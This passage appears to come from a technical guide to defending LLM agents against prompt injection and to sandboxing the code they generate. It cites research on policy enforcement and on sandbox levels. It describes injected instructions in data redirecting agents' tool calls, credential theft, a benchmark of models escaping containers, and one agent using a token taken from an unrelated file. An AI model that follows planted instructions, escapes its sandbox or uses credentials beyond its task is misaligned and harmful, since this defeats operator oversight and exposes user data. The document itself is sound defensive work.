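Programmers sometimes let a model write whole commands but allow only certain command names. This limits the model much less than it appears to, because an allowed command can have dangerous options. The search command `find` has documented options that delete the files it finds or run other programs on them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that an agent restricted to `find` could still run arbitrary code. Commands that are harmless alone can also do harm together. An agent allowed only `find` and `mv`, which moves files, could put confidential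 documents on a public network drive.

Letting a model choose any options for a command is like letting it call any function in a `SELECT`. A safer design is a tool such as `find_reports(name_contains, modified_after)`, where the program chooses the command and every option, and the model supplies only two values. The model can't use this tool to search by file size until a programmer adds a third parameter.

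### One SQL tool or several narrow ones

For the database, the retailer can likewise offer either one tool, `run_sql(query)`, or several narrow ones with prewritten queries, such as `sales_by_region(start, end)` and `repeat_customers(start, end, region)`. With the narrow tools, the retailer only has to check two dates and a region.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through an agent very much like the retailer's, which writes SQL, analyses the results in Python and repeats until it is satisfied. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They compare four designs:

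- With no restrictions, anyone can explore the data without programming skills, but instructions planted in the database or in the question can lead to stolen or altered data.
- If the model writes the query and the analysis code without ever seeing the rows, text in the database can't influence it. The agent can still run a query and draw a chart. It can no longer judge whether the data answers the question.
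- A sandbox for the Python code costs no usefulness, but data can still leak through the analysis and the charts.
- Asking the user to approve every step is impractical, because the number of requests grows with every query. Automatic filters produce false alarms, and attackers can mislead them.

The second design can leak data if the program returns database errors to the model. PostgreSQL quotes the offending value when it can't convert text to a number, so an error message can contain part of a delivery note. The program should return only the error code.

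Elsewhere in the paper, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call an agent immune to prompt injection if it only selects from predefined actions, including SQL queries with placeholders, and never sees the results. The immunity depends on both fixing the queries and withholding the results. If the model reads the rows that `repeat_customers` returns, an instruction in one of them can still affect which tool it calls next and with which values.

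| Design | Question nobody foresaw | Instruction in a delivery note | What the retailer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free SQL, model sees results | can answer | can change any later query or call | little usefulness |
| Free SQL, model doesn't see results | can often answer | can't reach the model | follow-up queries based on the data |
| Narrow tools, model sees results | can't answer unless the tools happen to cover it | can change which tool runs and with which values | new questions |
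| Narrow tools, model doesn't see results | can't answer | can't reach the model | new questions and any interpretation |

A retailer can use different designs for different tasks. Free-form queries are most useful for reading, where a restricted role already prevents writes. Sending reports, issuing refunds and changing orders involve few kinds of action, so narrow tools sacrifice little flexibility there and remove more risk than they would for reading.

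### Missing checks in three MCP servers

Akamai used an automated tool with AI support to review about 300 official MCP servers. Its 2026 findings on three of them describe servers that checked one argument or property but neglected another.

The server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, verified who was calling and validated the query. But its `exec_query` function also took a database name, `db_name`, which the server put in front of the query as plain text without validating it, so the name could contain SQL. The validator also inspected only the first part of the query, which made the problem worse. Apache released a patch for the flaw, CVE-2025-66335, in December 2025. A database name is easy to check because the server can compare it with the list of existing databases.

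The Apache Pinot server with the weak `SELECT` check, described in an earlier section, also didn't authenticate callers when it ran over HTTP. Even a perfect query check would have left the data open to anyone who could reach the server. The flaw, CVE-2026-49257, received the maximum severity score of 10.0. StarTree, which maintains the server, added optional authentication, but the weak query check remains in the code.

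Alibaba's server for its RDS database service had a tool that accepted a search text and returned descriptions of tables. The tool couldn't run SQL, so no argument to it was dangerous, but the server didn't check whether the caller was allowed to see table names and structures. Alibaba decided not to fix this flaw, CVE-2026-9680, which affects all versions.

Akamai calls the three servers representative of a wider problem, but three published cases out of 300 don't establish a failure rate. A schema alone wouldn't have been enough for any of the three, because a harmful call could consist entirely of text values in the right fields.

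### Policies that decide on each call

The server applies the same permissions to every task. The analyst is allowed to email dozens of colleagues, so the server would allow a report to be sent to any of them, even when the task names only Maria Lindqvist. Several research systems narrow the permissions to those needed for the current task.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the call. Progent applies the rules that forbid calls first and blocks any call that matches no rule. For the analyst's request, the rules might allow `send_report` only when the recipient is Maria Lindqvist. If a delivery note then leads the model to write to someone else, Progent blocks the call and returns an explanation, so the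 agent can carry on with its task.

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. The model proposes changes to the rules as the agent learns more. Progent checks each change with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't. If there is none, the change takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval from a person or a fixed rule, whichever the operator chooses. In the tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

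Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of prompt injection attacks. AgentDojo covers banking, team chat, travel and office work, and ASB covers ten other scenarios. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Benchmark and policy | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first policy never changed | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, every change accepted | 1.0% |
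| AgentDojo, a person reviews the policy and each expansion | 0% |
| ASB, no defence | 70.3% |
| ASB, every change accepted | 3.9% |
| ASB, rules written by hand | 0% |

When Progent accepted every change, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. The 1.0% and 3.9% are mainly evidence that the model wrote good policies. They are little evidence about the solver, because Progent accepted every expansion the solver found in those tests. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools.

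*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that malicious text in a tool's results may lead to looser rules. The solver prevents this loosening only if someone refuses the bad changes. Progent also can't check calls that bypass it, such as calls to the agent's built-in tools when Progent runs as a separate proxy. This breaks Anderson's rule that every access must go through the mechanism.

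CaMeL, another system from 2025, turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python, runs it, and also tracks where each piece of data came from. A policy can then refuse a recipient whose address came from a delivery note, even if the address belongs to a colleague. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a network rule that permits email but can't distinguish a normal message from one that carries stolen data. It also criticises the use of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove where data can flow, and proposes a simpler, purpose-built language.

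Tracking where data comes from has drawbacks. Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful, and that FIDES, a similar system, needs someone to label every data source in advance. They criticise two other systems, Conseca and DRIFT, for relying on model-written policies with no deterministic check of changes. Shi and colleagues are judging competitors to their own system, but the design differences are real.

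Even a program fixed in advance leaves some arguments open to attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email, though not its recipient.

Progent and CaMeL both trust the user's request, so neither would reliably stop the theft in Anthropic's exercise, where an employee unknowingly submitted the malicious prompt. A request can also be ambiguous. If the analyst writes "send it to Lindqvist" and the address book lists two Lindqvists, the model that writes the policy may choose the courier, and Progent will then allow the call.

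## Isolating generated code while it runs

Narrow tools work when a programmer can list the useful actions in advance. But the retailer's analyst agent also writes Python to clean data and draw charts, and nobody can list everything that code may need to do. The code therefore has to run in a sandbox, without the permissions of the agent's own program.

A program can do arithmetic and change its own memory without help. To open a file, contact another computer or start another program, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. A sandbox puts a component between the code and the host, the machine running the code. The best way to judge a sandbox is by which component must fail before the code reaches the host.

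Three common precautions are not sandboxes, because the code can reach the host while they work exactly as intended:

- A *timeout* ends a program after a set period, but a program can delete a folder in a few milliseconds.
- A *working directory* is the folder where a program starts looking for files. The program can open a file elsewhere by giving its full path.
- A *source filter* searches the code for forbidden words before it runs, and has no control over the code afterwards.

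### Why banning names in Python is weak

Programmers often try to make Python safe by rejecting code that mentions `open`, `eval` or the `os` module, or by removing those names from the interpreter. This works poorly for several reasons:

- Python can look up names while a program runs, and the program can assemble a name from pieces. The source text need not contain the forbidden word.
- Python objects have links to their classes, and from there to other parts of the interpreter. Code can follow those links to a function after a programmer has removed its name.
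- Permitted packages can do the forbidden things. The pandas package, which the agent needs for handling tables, has its own functions for reading and writing files.

Like a keyword denylist for SQL, a ban also blocks harmless code, such as a program that uses a column called `open` for a shop's opening time.

Filtering by command name is also unreliable, because hostile code can rename a forbidden program or include its own version, as Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock*. Their Linux sandbox, also called Sandlock, uses command names only as a signal, for example to log a command or tighten other rules for the rest of the run. A name filter in front of a real sandbox can also help by catching some mistakes early.

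### Process restrictions

The lightest sandboxes have the host's own kernel refuse certain system calls from one process and from every process it starts. On macOS, Seatbelt compares each operation with a profile of permitted files and connections. Linux has several mechanisms, which sandboxes usually combine:

- *Namespaces* give a process its own view of files, other processes and the network. *Bubblewrap* is a small program that starts a command in new namespaces containing only chosen folders.
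- *Seccomp* filters system calls by their type and simple argument values. It can refuse a whole type of call, but it can't check a file name, because the call contains only the name's address in memory.
- *Landlock* restricts which folders and network ports a process can use. A program can apply it to itself without administrator rights.

When the agent's code tries to open a file, the host kernel checks these rules and either opens the file or returns an error. The code shares the host's kernel, so it can escape if a rule is too loose or if the kernel has a bug in a system call the rules permit.

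Some rules depend on facts known only at run time, such as which server a program is about to contact. Seccomp can pause the program's system call while a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox, checks whether to allow it. The program could change the address after the supervisor checks it but before the kernel uses it. Sandlock's supervisor prevents this by copying the address, checking the copy, and using that copy to make the connection itself.

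On a Linux workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. In Docker, the most common container software, the command took roughly a quarter of a second from start to finish, about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. The database Redis ran as fast in Sandlock as without a sandbox, but reached about 76% of that speed in Docker. Network rules for particular servers add about 35 microseconds to each exchange of messages, which hardly matters next to a model's response time. Wang's company develops Sandlock, and the tests used one machine, but the short start-up delay is plausible because the kernel only has to load some rules.

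### Containers

A container also uses namespaces and usually a seccomp filter. It adds limits on memory and processor use, and an image that supplies the files the code will see, which makes the environment easier to reproduce than with bubblewrap. System calls still go to the host kernel, so moving from bubblewrap to a container does not by itself create a stronger boundary.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container platform Kubernetes, says a single kernel vulnerability can let code escape a standard container, and recommends stronger isolation for generated code. Poor configuration can also let code escape, even without a bug. For example, programs start and manage containers through Docker's control socket, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that access to this socket effectively gives access to the host.

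### gVisor's user-space kernel

gVisor, which Google develops, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called Sentry, is an ordinary program that receives the code's system calls and handles most of them itself. A separate process, Gofer, passes file requests to the host. Code that exploits a bug in Sentry controls only the Sentry process, which may make far fewer types of host system call than a normal program. To reach the host, the code usually needs a second flaw, in the host kernel or in Gofer.

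The protection is weaker than a virtual machine's because the host still handles some system calls, as *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) points out.

According to *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare setting, gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and about 20% to 40% overhead to sequential file reads. The paper calls this acceptable because the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. That reasoning applies to an agent that spends most of its time waiting for its model. The retailer's code may spend most of its time reading large files, so the retailer should measure the overhead on its own jobs.

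### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that browsers and other runtimes can execute. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can't make system calls. The only outside functions it can call are those the runtime supplies, so it can't open a network connection unless the runtime supplies a function for that. The program can reach the host if the runtime has a bug or if one of the supplied functions allows too much.

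This list of functions is a true allowlist, but Python takes extra work because the interpreter and every package that includes compiled code, as most data packages do, must run as WebAssembly. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists 22 agent sandboxes, and only one, Capsule, has WebAssembly as its stated boundary. WebAssembly suits small calculations with a few known packages better than an analyst agent that may need a new package at any time.

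### MicroVMs and full virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which handles the code's system calls. That kernel accesses disks and networks through virtual devices provided by the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host. Code that takes over the kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the monitor or in the hypervisor, the software that uses the processor's virtualisation features to keep machines apart.

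A microVM is a virtual machine with as few virtual devices as possible. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that runs every agent job in its own microVM using Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor built for short cloud jobs. Its designers chose Firecracker as the strongest isolation that still starts quickly enough to give each job its own microVM. Kata Containers runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine. A full virtual machine can run an unmodified operating system but usually takes longer to boot. It isn't necessarily safer than a microVM, because each extra virtual device adds code in which an attacker might find a flaw.

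*A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) complicates this order. It measured how much host kernel code each platform used and found that containers used almost the least. But code in a container can still make hundreds of system calls that an ordinary workload never makes, and any of them may contain a bug. The study also found that virtual machines always slowed networking and memory, and that containers with added isolation performed worst overall. These products have changed since 2021, so the speed results are mainly of historical interest.

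The table sets out the levels. The start-up times come from different machines and methods.

| Level | What handles a system call | What must fail | Reported start-up | Reported running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | host kernel, after checking rules | host kernel, or a rule is too loose | 5 ms extra for Sandlock | none measurable for Redis in Sandlock |
| Container | host kernel | host kernel or the configuration | 0.26 to 0.57 s | Redis at 76% of normal speed |
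| gVisor | mostly Sentry | Sentry, then usually the host kernel | 0.2 to 0.68 s | file reads 20–40% slower |
| WebAssembly | runtime, through supplied functions | runtime or a supplied function | no comparable figure | no comparable figure |
| MicroVM | its own kernel | monitor or hypervisor | 0.1 s to boot, about 2 s until a container runs | some network and memory cost |
| Full virtual machine | its own kernel | monitor or hypervisor | usually longer than a microVM | some network and memory cost |

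### What start-up times leave out

The two figures in the microVM row are very different because they measure different things. Wang and Zheng's comparison, which lists Firecracker at about 100 milliseconds, includes values for systems they didn't test. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured the full time until a container was running and got 0.57 seconds for Docker, 0.68 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata and 2.4 for Firecracker. It explains that the well-known Firecracker figure covers only the machine's boot. The paper also presents a competing product, Edera, so its authors had a reason to include the full startup time.

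For an agent that analyses data, loading packages can take longer than starting any of these sandboxes. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container that needed pandas and two other large packages, on a machine without a copy of the image. The code was ready to run after 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. Even with everything on disk, importing a single package took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds when Python had compiled it in advance, and longer otherwise.

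Their system, Readie, avoids most of this with snapshots, which are saved copies of a gVisor sandbox's memory after it has imported certain packages. The time to prepare a sandbox is roughly

*T* = 0.32 + 0.0031*m* + *i*

where *T* is in seconds, *m* is the snapshot's size in megabytes, and *i* is the time to import any packages that the snapshot lacks. A 100-megabyte snapshot that contains everything needed takes about 0.63 seconds. Adding packages lowers *i* for code that uses them but raises *m* for everyone, so Readie keeps several small snapshots and picks the fastest for each script.

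In a test with 1,535 scripts, average preparation time was about 0.8 seconds with 33 snapshots, 4.9 seconds with one large image that contained common packages, and 17 seconds when each script installed its own packages. On three collections of agent tasks, preparation was nine times faster than in the sandboxes supplied with the tasks, but total time fell only from 4.4 to 3.35 hours because running the code took up much of the rest. Snapshots can change results, since some Python packages alter others when they load. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest leaving those packages out.

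*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends starting sandboxes before they are needed. It also recommends a fresh sandbox for every session, because a reused one can carry data or altered files from one user to the next. A pool of waiting sandboxes should therefore contain only unused ones.

### Choosing a level

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) measures whether models can escape containers with deliberately added weaknesses. Its updated version reports that Claude Mythos Preview saturates the benchmark. This doesn't show that models can escape a patched, well-configured container, but it does mean that nobody should rely on a capable model to miss a weakness in one. A container that shares the host's kernel is therefore a poor choice as the only boundary around code that may be hostile, whether because of the model itself or because of text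 it has read.

Wang and Zheng, whose own product shares the host's kernel, recommend microVMs for hostile code from several customers. For the retailer's 300 sellers, that means a separate microVM for each session. The analyst agent works for a single company, so gVisor on a server that holds nothing else of value is a reasonable alternative. Process restrictions suit a programmer's laptop better, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute and needs the programmer's own tools. The retailer can also use them inside a virtual machine as a second layer.

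### Limits on time, memory and processes

Code that never leaves its sandbox can still use up the host's resources. Each sandbox therefore needs four limits:

- *Processor time* is how long the code keeps a processor busy. A program that waits for a reply uses almost none.
- *Memory* is how much working storage all the sandbox's processes use together.
- *Process count* limits how many processes exist at once, which stops a program that keeps starting copies of itself.
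- *Duration* is the time on the clock, and catches a program that waits forever.

None of these limits replaces the others. Suppose the model's code again omits the condition that joins orders to customers, this time in Python. Storing one 8-byte number for each of the 80 billion pairings would take 640 gigabytes. With a 60-second timeout but no memory limit, the code could exhaust the server's memory and disrupt other jobs well before the timeout. A 2-gigabyte memory limit would confine the failure to this job.

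On Linux, these limits usually rely on cgroups, a kernel feature that counts the resources used by a group of processes. *AgentCgroup* (2026) explains that cgroups have two memory thresholds. Above `memory.high`, the kernel slows the processes down and tries to recover memory. If they exceed `memory.max` and the kernel can't free enough, it kills one or more of them. Both are useful because the memory an agent needs varies so much between actions. Reading a file takes very little, while compiling a program can take gigabytes.

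A controller can also set a different soft threshold for each tool call. *TideSand* (2026) tests a version of AgentCgroup's controller that allows 256 mebibytes of extra memory for simple file and shell commands, 1 gibibyte for downloading packages, and up to the sandbox's full limit for anything else. If the controller puts a call in too low a class, the call slows down, and after 30 seconds of throttling it moves to a higher class. Misclassifying a call doesn't endanger the host, because the hard limit still applies.

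Sandlock works without cgroups because they usually need administrator rights. Its supervisor adds up the memory the code requests and ends the process if the total is too high. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for accidental overuse but recommend cgroups for code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory. Limiting a virtual machine is simpler because the host fixes its memory size.

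When the code runs out of time, the program that manages the sandbox must stop every process in it, since child processes can keep running after their parent ends. As with a database timeout, the program should also tell the model which limit the code reached, for example "Stopped at the 2 GB memory limit".

### Anthropic's three arrangements

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it isolates code in three products. Each uses a different level.

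| Product | Where code runs | Boundary | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container, new for each session | anyone |
| Claude Code | user's computer | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | mostly programmers |
| Claude Cowork | user's computer | virtual machine | office workers |

On claude.ai, the code doesn't run on the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and isolate customers from one another. A temporary container is enough because the code doesn't need the files or programs on the user's computer.

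Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says that Claude Code's operating system restrictions cover a command and every program it starts, and avoid the overhead of a container. In Anthropic's internal use, the restrictions reduced permission requests by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. The arrangement also relies on users being able to read a shell command and judge whether it should run with wider rights.

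Cowork's users often can't do that, so Anthropic gave the product a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement, a virtual machine that can access only the folders they select. At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that communicates with the model onto the host and kept the generated code in the virtual machine, so the agent can now explain a start-up failure and help fix it. Anthropic says the move made little difference to security, because the virtual machine still limits the code's access to files and the network.

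A sandbox restricts only the code that runs inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) run on the host. Anthropic therefore says the built-in sandbox isn't enough for unattended work, and advises running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. Cowork has a similar gap because local MCP servers run outside its virtual machine, like any other program the user installs.

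Anthropic found gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors dependable across the three products. Its most serious incident came from a failure in a network proxy that it had built itself. Three flaws in Claude Code were also in Anthropic's own code, which acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code read those settings only after the user agrees.

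This is one company's account of its own products, and established sandboxes have had serious flaws too. But the explanation is convincing, because skilled attackers have tested gVisor and seccomp for years, whereas only a few people may have examined a new proxy. A retailer should use an existing sandbox and spend its review time on the code that connects the sandbox to other systems.

Cowork's virtual machine has also made monitoring harder for companies' security teams. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. The software detects the virtual machine only as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that chooses a virtual machine should plan for its own logging inside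 it.

### SideKernel

Prasakis published SideKernel, a microVM for coding agents on Macs, in October 2026. He began by asking why so few programmers use a sandbox. Of the 80 people who answered his online survey, 68 used coding agents, but only 26 of those ran them in a sandbox at the time. Another 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one. A third of the 68 worked in security, so he expects sandbox use to be lower among programmers in general.

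Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, 8 complained about setting up their tools again, 8 about network connections, and 7 about sharing files with the host. Only 4 said the sandbox was slow. The sample is small and informal, but it suggests that cutting another tenth of a second from the start-up time would persuade few people to use a sandbox.

SideKernel tries to remove those obstacles:

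1. The user types one command in a project folder.
2. A monitor built on Apple's virtualisation software starts a new microVM with a small Linux kernel.
3. The project folder appears inside it, along with the user's settings for Claude Code.
4. A program on the host adds the user's login details to requests for the model, so that they stay out of the microVM during normal use.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products on 23 features, such as whether installed packages survive a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12 each. SideKernel had 8 of the 9 file-sharing features, compared with Docker's 6, but only 3 of the 5 network-control features, all of which Docker had. Prasakis wrote the tests, built one of the products and did the scoring, though he fixed the criteria beforehand. The scores measure whether a feature exists, not whether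 it is easy to use or secure.

SideKernel is good evidence that a microVM can be practical on a laptop, though he published no start-up times. It doesn't show that this microVM is safe, and nobody has formally reviewed its security. Some of its convenience also adds risk. The agent can change or delete anything in the project folder, and any network service it starts in the microVM automatically becomes reachable from the Mac.

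### When the sandbox can't start

A sandbox may fail to start because a package is missing or the operating system doesn't support it. The program that launches it can then fail closed (refuse to run the code) or fail open (run the code without the sandbox).

If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to Anthropic's documentation as of June 2026. An administrator can set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` to prevent Claude Code from starting in that case. A separate setting controls whether a command that fails inside a working sandbox may run outside it.

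The default lets a programmer on an unsupported system keep working, which may be reasonable if they read the warning. It is a poor choice for an unattended job because nobody would see the warning. The retailer could believe for months that a server was running generated code in a sandbox when it wasn't.

By contrast, Sandlock won't run if the Linux kernel lacks the Landlock features it needs, and Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime won't start if its settings file is invalid. If the default settings file doesn't exist, Anthropic's runtime starts with network access blocked and writing limited to a few folders of its own.

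A sandbox can also start when some of its restrictions aren't working. On Linux, for example, Claude Code's sandbox can start without the optional seccomp filter it needs to block Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Before each unattended job, the retailer can therefore run a small program in the sandbox that tries to write to a forbidden test folder, contact a forbidden test server and exceed the memory limit. If any attempt succeeds, the job shouldn't start.

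## Limiting which files generated code can read and change

A sandbox enforces the file rules it is given, so even a microVM protects little if those rules are loose. If the retailer shares an employee's whole home directory with the sandbox, the analyst agent's Python can read or delete every file in that directory without escaping the microVM.

File rules can limit four operations, and each limit prevents a different harm:

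- Limits on *reading* keep code from copying secrets, such as payroll figures and passwords.
- Limits on *writing* keep code from changing data, or from leaving behind a file that does harm later.
- Limits on *deleting* prevent lost work.
- Limits on *executing* keep code from starting other programs, including ones it has just downloaded.

Reading, writing, deleting and executing files are overlapping operations. On Linux, deleting a file normally requires write permission for its folder, not for the file itself, so code can still delete a write-protected file in a writable folder. Code that may write but not delete can still erase a file's contents. Python only has to read a script to run it, so a ban on executing files in a folder stops compiled programs there but not Python scripts.

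### What coding agents allow by default

The main coding agents restrict writing files much more than reading them. The table compares the defaults in Anthropic's documentation as of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI on macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | user turns it on | on | user turns it on |
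| Writing, with the sandbox on | working folder | project and temporary folders; Codex recommends read-only mode if the project has no version control | project folder |
| Reading, with the sandbox on | whole computer, except certain folders | almost anywhere | broad |

Gemini CLI also has strict macOS profiles that limit which files the code can read. If it runs in a container instead, the code can access only the project folder and any other folders the user adds. The added folders are read-only unless the user chooses otherwise.

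Lyalin and Mullen (2026), in *An important update*, announced that Gemini CLI would stop working for Google's consumer accounts on 18 June 2026, while companies with a licence and holders of paid API keys could keep it. Its replacement is Antigravity CLI. The settings screen in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows the sandbox turned off, access outside the project turned off, and tool calls set to wait for the user's review. Without a sandbox, a shell command runs with all the user's rights, so probably only the agent's own program enforces the limit on access outside the project.

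### Why open reading exposes credentials

Programmers' computers store many credentials in ordinary files. On macOS and Linux, the folder `~/.ssh` (`~` is the home directory) contains keys for logging in to servers, and `~/.aws/credentials` contains keys for Amazon's cloud. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's default rules let sandboxed commands read both. Limits on changing files don't protect these keys, because anyone who has a copy of a key can use it.

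A stranger can't use a key that code has read until the key leaves the computer, but it can leave without the code sending it over the network. The agent's program sends command output, which may include the key, to the model's provider as part of the text the model reads. The model can then repeat the key in a report, in an argument to an MCP server outside the sandbox, or in a project file that somebody later publishes. The agent can also use the key itself, as the PocketOS agent did with a token from an unrelated file.

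In Anthropic's credential-theft exercise, keeping `~/.aws` out of reach would have stopped the theft, as would blocking the outgoing request.

Vendors have reason to leave reading open, because compilers, package managers and other tools read libraries and settings from all over the computer, and a narrow rule breaks some of them. One way to protect secrets is to block the folders known to contain them, but a denylist that includes `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws` may still omit the browser's saved sessions or another cloud provider's keys.

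It is safer to block the whole home directory and then reopen the project. In Claude Code, these lines in the project's settings file do that:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The dot means the project folder because the lines are in the project's settings. In the user's own settings it would mean `~/.claude`, and the project would stay blocked, which is inconvenient but safe. Claude Code merges the lists from all settings files, so a programmer can reopen more folders than their company intended. Administrators can prevent this with `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore everyone else's additions.

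Codex can restrict access further with permission profiles, which are in beta. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes an example that denies reading everywhere, then allows access to the project and a minimal set of system folders that common tools need. Each rule sets a path to `read`, `write` or `deny`. The rule with the more specific path takes precedence, and `deny` takes precedence if two rules name the same path.

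Rules can also use patterns, such as `**/*.env` for the files where many projects keep passwords. On Linux and Windows, Codex may search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and only down to a set depth. A password file that is in a deeper folder or is added during the job may therefore stay readable.

### A file policy for the analyst agent

The retailer's agent runs on a server and doesn't need a programmer's tools, so its sandbox can start empty. The program that manages the sandbox then mounts a few folders, making them appear at chosen paths inside it.

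| Path in the sandbox | Contents | Read | Write | Delete | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/usr` | Python and permitted packages | yes | no | no | yes |
| `/data` | results of this task's queries | yes | no | no | no |
| `/output` | finished charts and tables | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `/tmp` | the generated script and temporary files | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Home directories and all other host folders | not mounted | no | no | no | no |

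For each task, the program does the following:

1. It creates new folders for `/data`, `/output` and `/tmp`, and copies the query results into the first.
2. It limits the size of `/output` and `/tmp`, so that runaway code can't fill the server's disk.
3. It sets the `HOME` variable to a folder in `/tmp`, because some packages, including the charting library matplotlib, store settings in the home directory.
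4. It runs the code.
5. It collects the finished files from `/output` and deletes the task's folders.

If the generated code tries to tidy up by deleting everything in `/data`, Linux returns an error, and the folder contains only copies anyway. If the code looks for keys in a home directory, it finds no such folder. It can delete files in `/output`, but that folder starts empty, so the code can lose only its own work.

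The policy doesn't control what the code puts into its results. A chart can still be wrong, and a table for the sales director can still list every customer in `/data`, so the program should copy only the columns the task needs into the sandbox. File rules also don't cover secrets in environment variables, the named settings a process receives when it starts, so the program shouldn't pass its own database password to the sandbox that way.

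### Mount modes and "no delete"

An agent that works on a user's existing files needs access to more than an empty output folder. Claude Cowork's virtual machine can access the folder a user chooses in one of three modes, which Anthropic calls read-only, read-write and read-write-no-delete. Companies can also restrict which folders employees may choose.

Read-only access suits an agent that has to summarise a folder of invoices. Read-write access lets the agent edit the invoices but also delete them. The third mode allows edits but not deletion, which suits tasks such as correcting a folder of documents. It prevents mass deletion when a clean-up command is given the wrong folder name.

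Ordinary Linux permissions can't easily express this mode, because the right to create files in a folder normally includes the right to delete them. OpenAI also defines `write` in Codex to include creating, renaming and deleting. Some mechanisms, such as Landlock, have separate rights for writing to a file and removing it.

Anthropic names the third mode but doesn't specify exactly what it blocks. Code can destroy a document without deleting it, by saving an empty version over it or by giving another file the document's name. A strict no-delete mode should at least block renaming one file over another. It can't block every overwrite, because editing a document means overwriting it.

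### Recovering files from Git and snapshots

An agent that is allowed to edit files can also damage them, so the user needs earlier copies. Version control systems such as Git store each version that somebody commits, or records in the project's history. OpenAI advises Codex users to start with no uncommitted changes, work on a separate branch and commit often, so that they can undo the agent's work in small steps.

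Git can restore only what somebody committed. Developers often set Git to ignore large data files and files with passwords, so those files have no history. Git normally keeps the history in a `.git` folder inside the project, so code that can delete the project can delete its history too.

Codex reduces this risk by keeping `.git` read-only for sandboxed commands, but a commit then needs wider permissions. In linked worktrees, which are extra working folders that share one repository, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands write to the shared `.git` folder, so they can commit, but blocks changes to its hooks or configuration. Code that can add to the history can also damage it, so with either agent the programmer should keep a copy on another server, under a login the agent doesn't have.

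A file-system snapshot records every file in a folder or disk as it was at one moment, including files not committed to version control. Taking one is quick and uses little space at first, because the file system only stores later changes. If a snapshot is taken before each task, a bad deletion loses at most one task's work. Snapshots usually stay on the same disk, so they don't replace a backup elsewhere, and the agent's account must not be able to delete them. Restoring files also doesn't help if the code has already copied a secret.

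### When a file name leads somewhere else

A rule about folders works only if a file is in the folder its name suggests. A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file or folder, and the operating system follows it automatically. Windows has a similar link for folders, called a junction. If `reports/latest.csv` is a link to the payroll file, a program that checks only the name will approve it and open the payroll file.

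A reliable check has three steps:

1. Resolve the path by following every link and every `..`, which means the parent folder, until only the real location remains.
2. Compare that location with the permitted folders, one folder name at a time. A plain text comparison would accept `/output-old` because it begins with `/output`.
3. Open exactly that location, and make sure nothing has changed since the check.

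Anthropic also describes resolving links in a path before checking that the path is inside Cowork's permitted folders, because a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. If the program is creating a new file, there is no file to resolve yet, so the program resolves the folder that will contain it.

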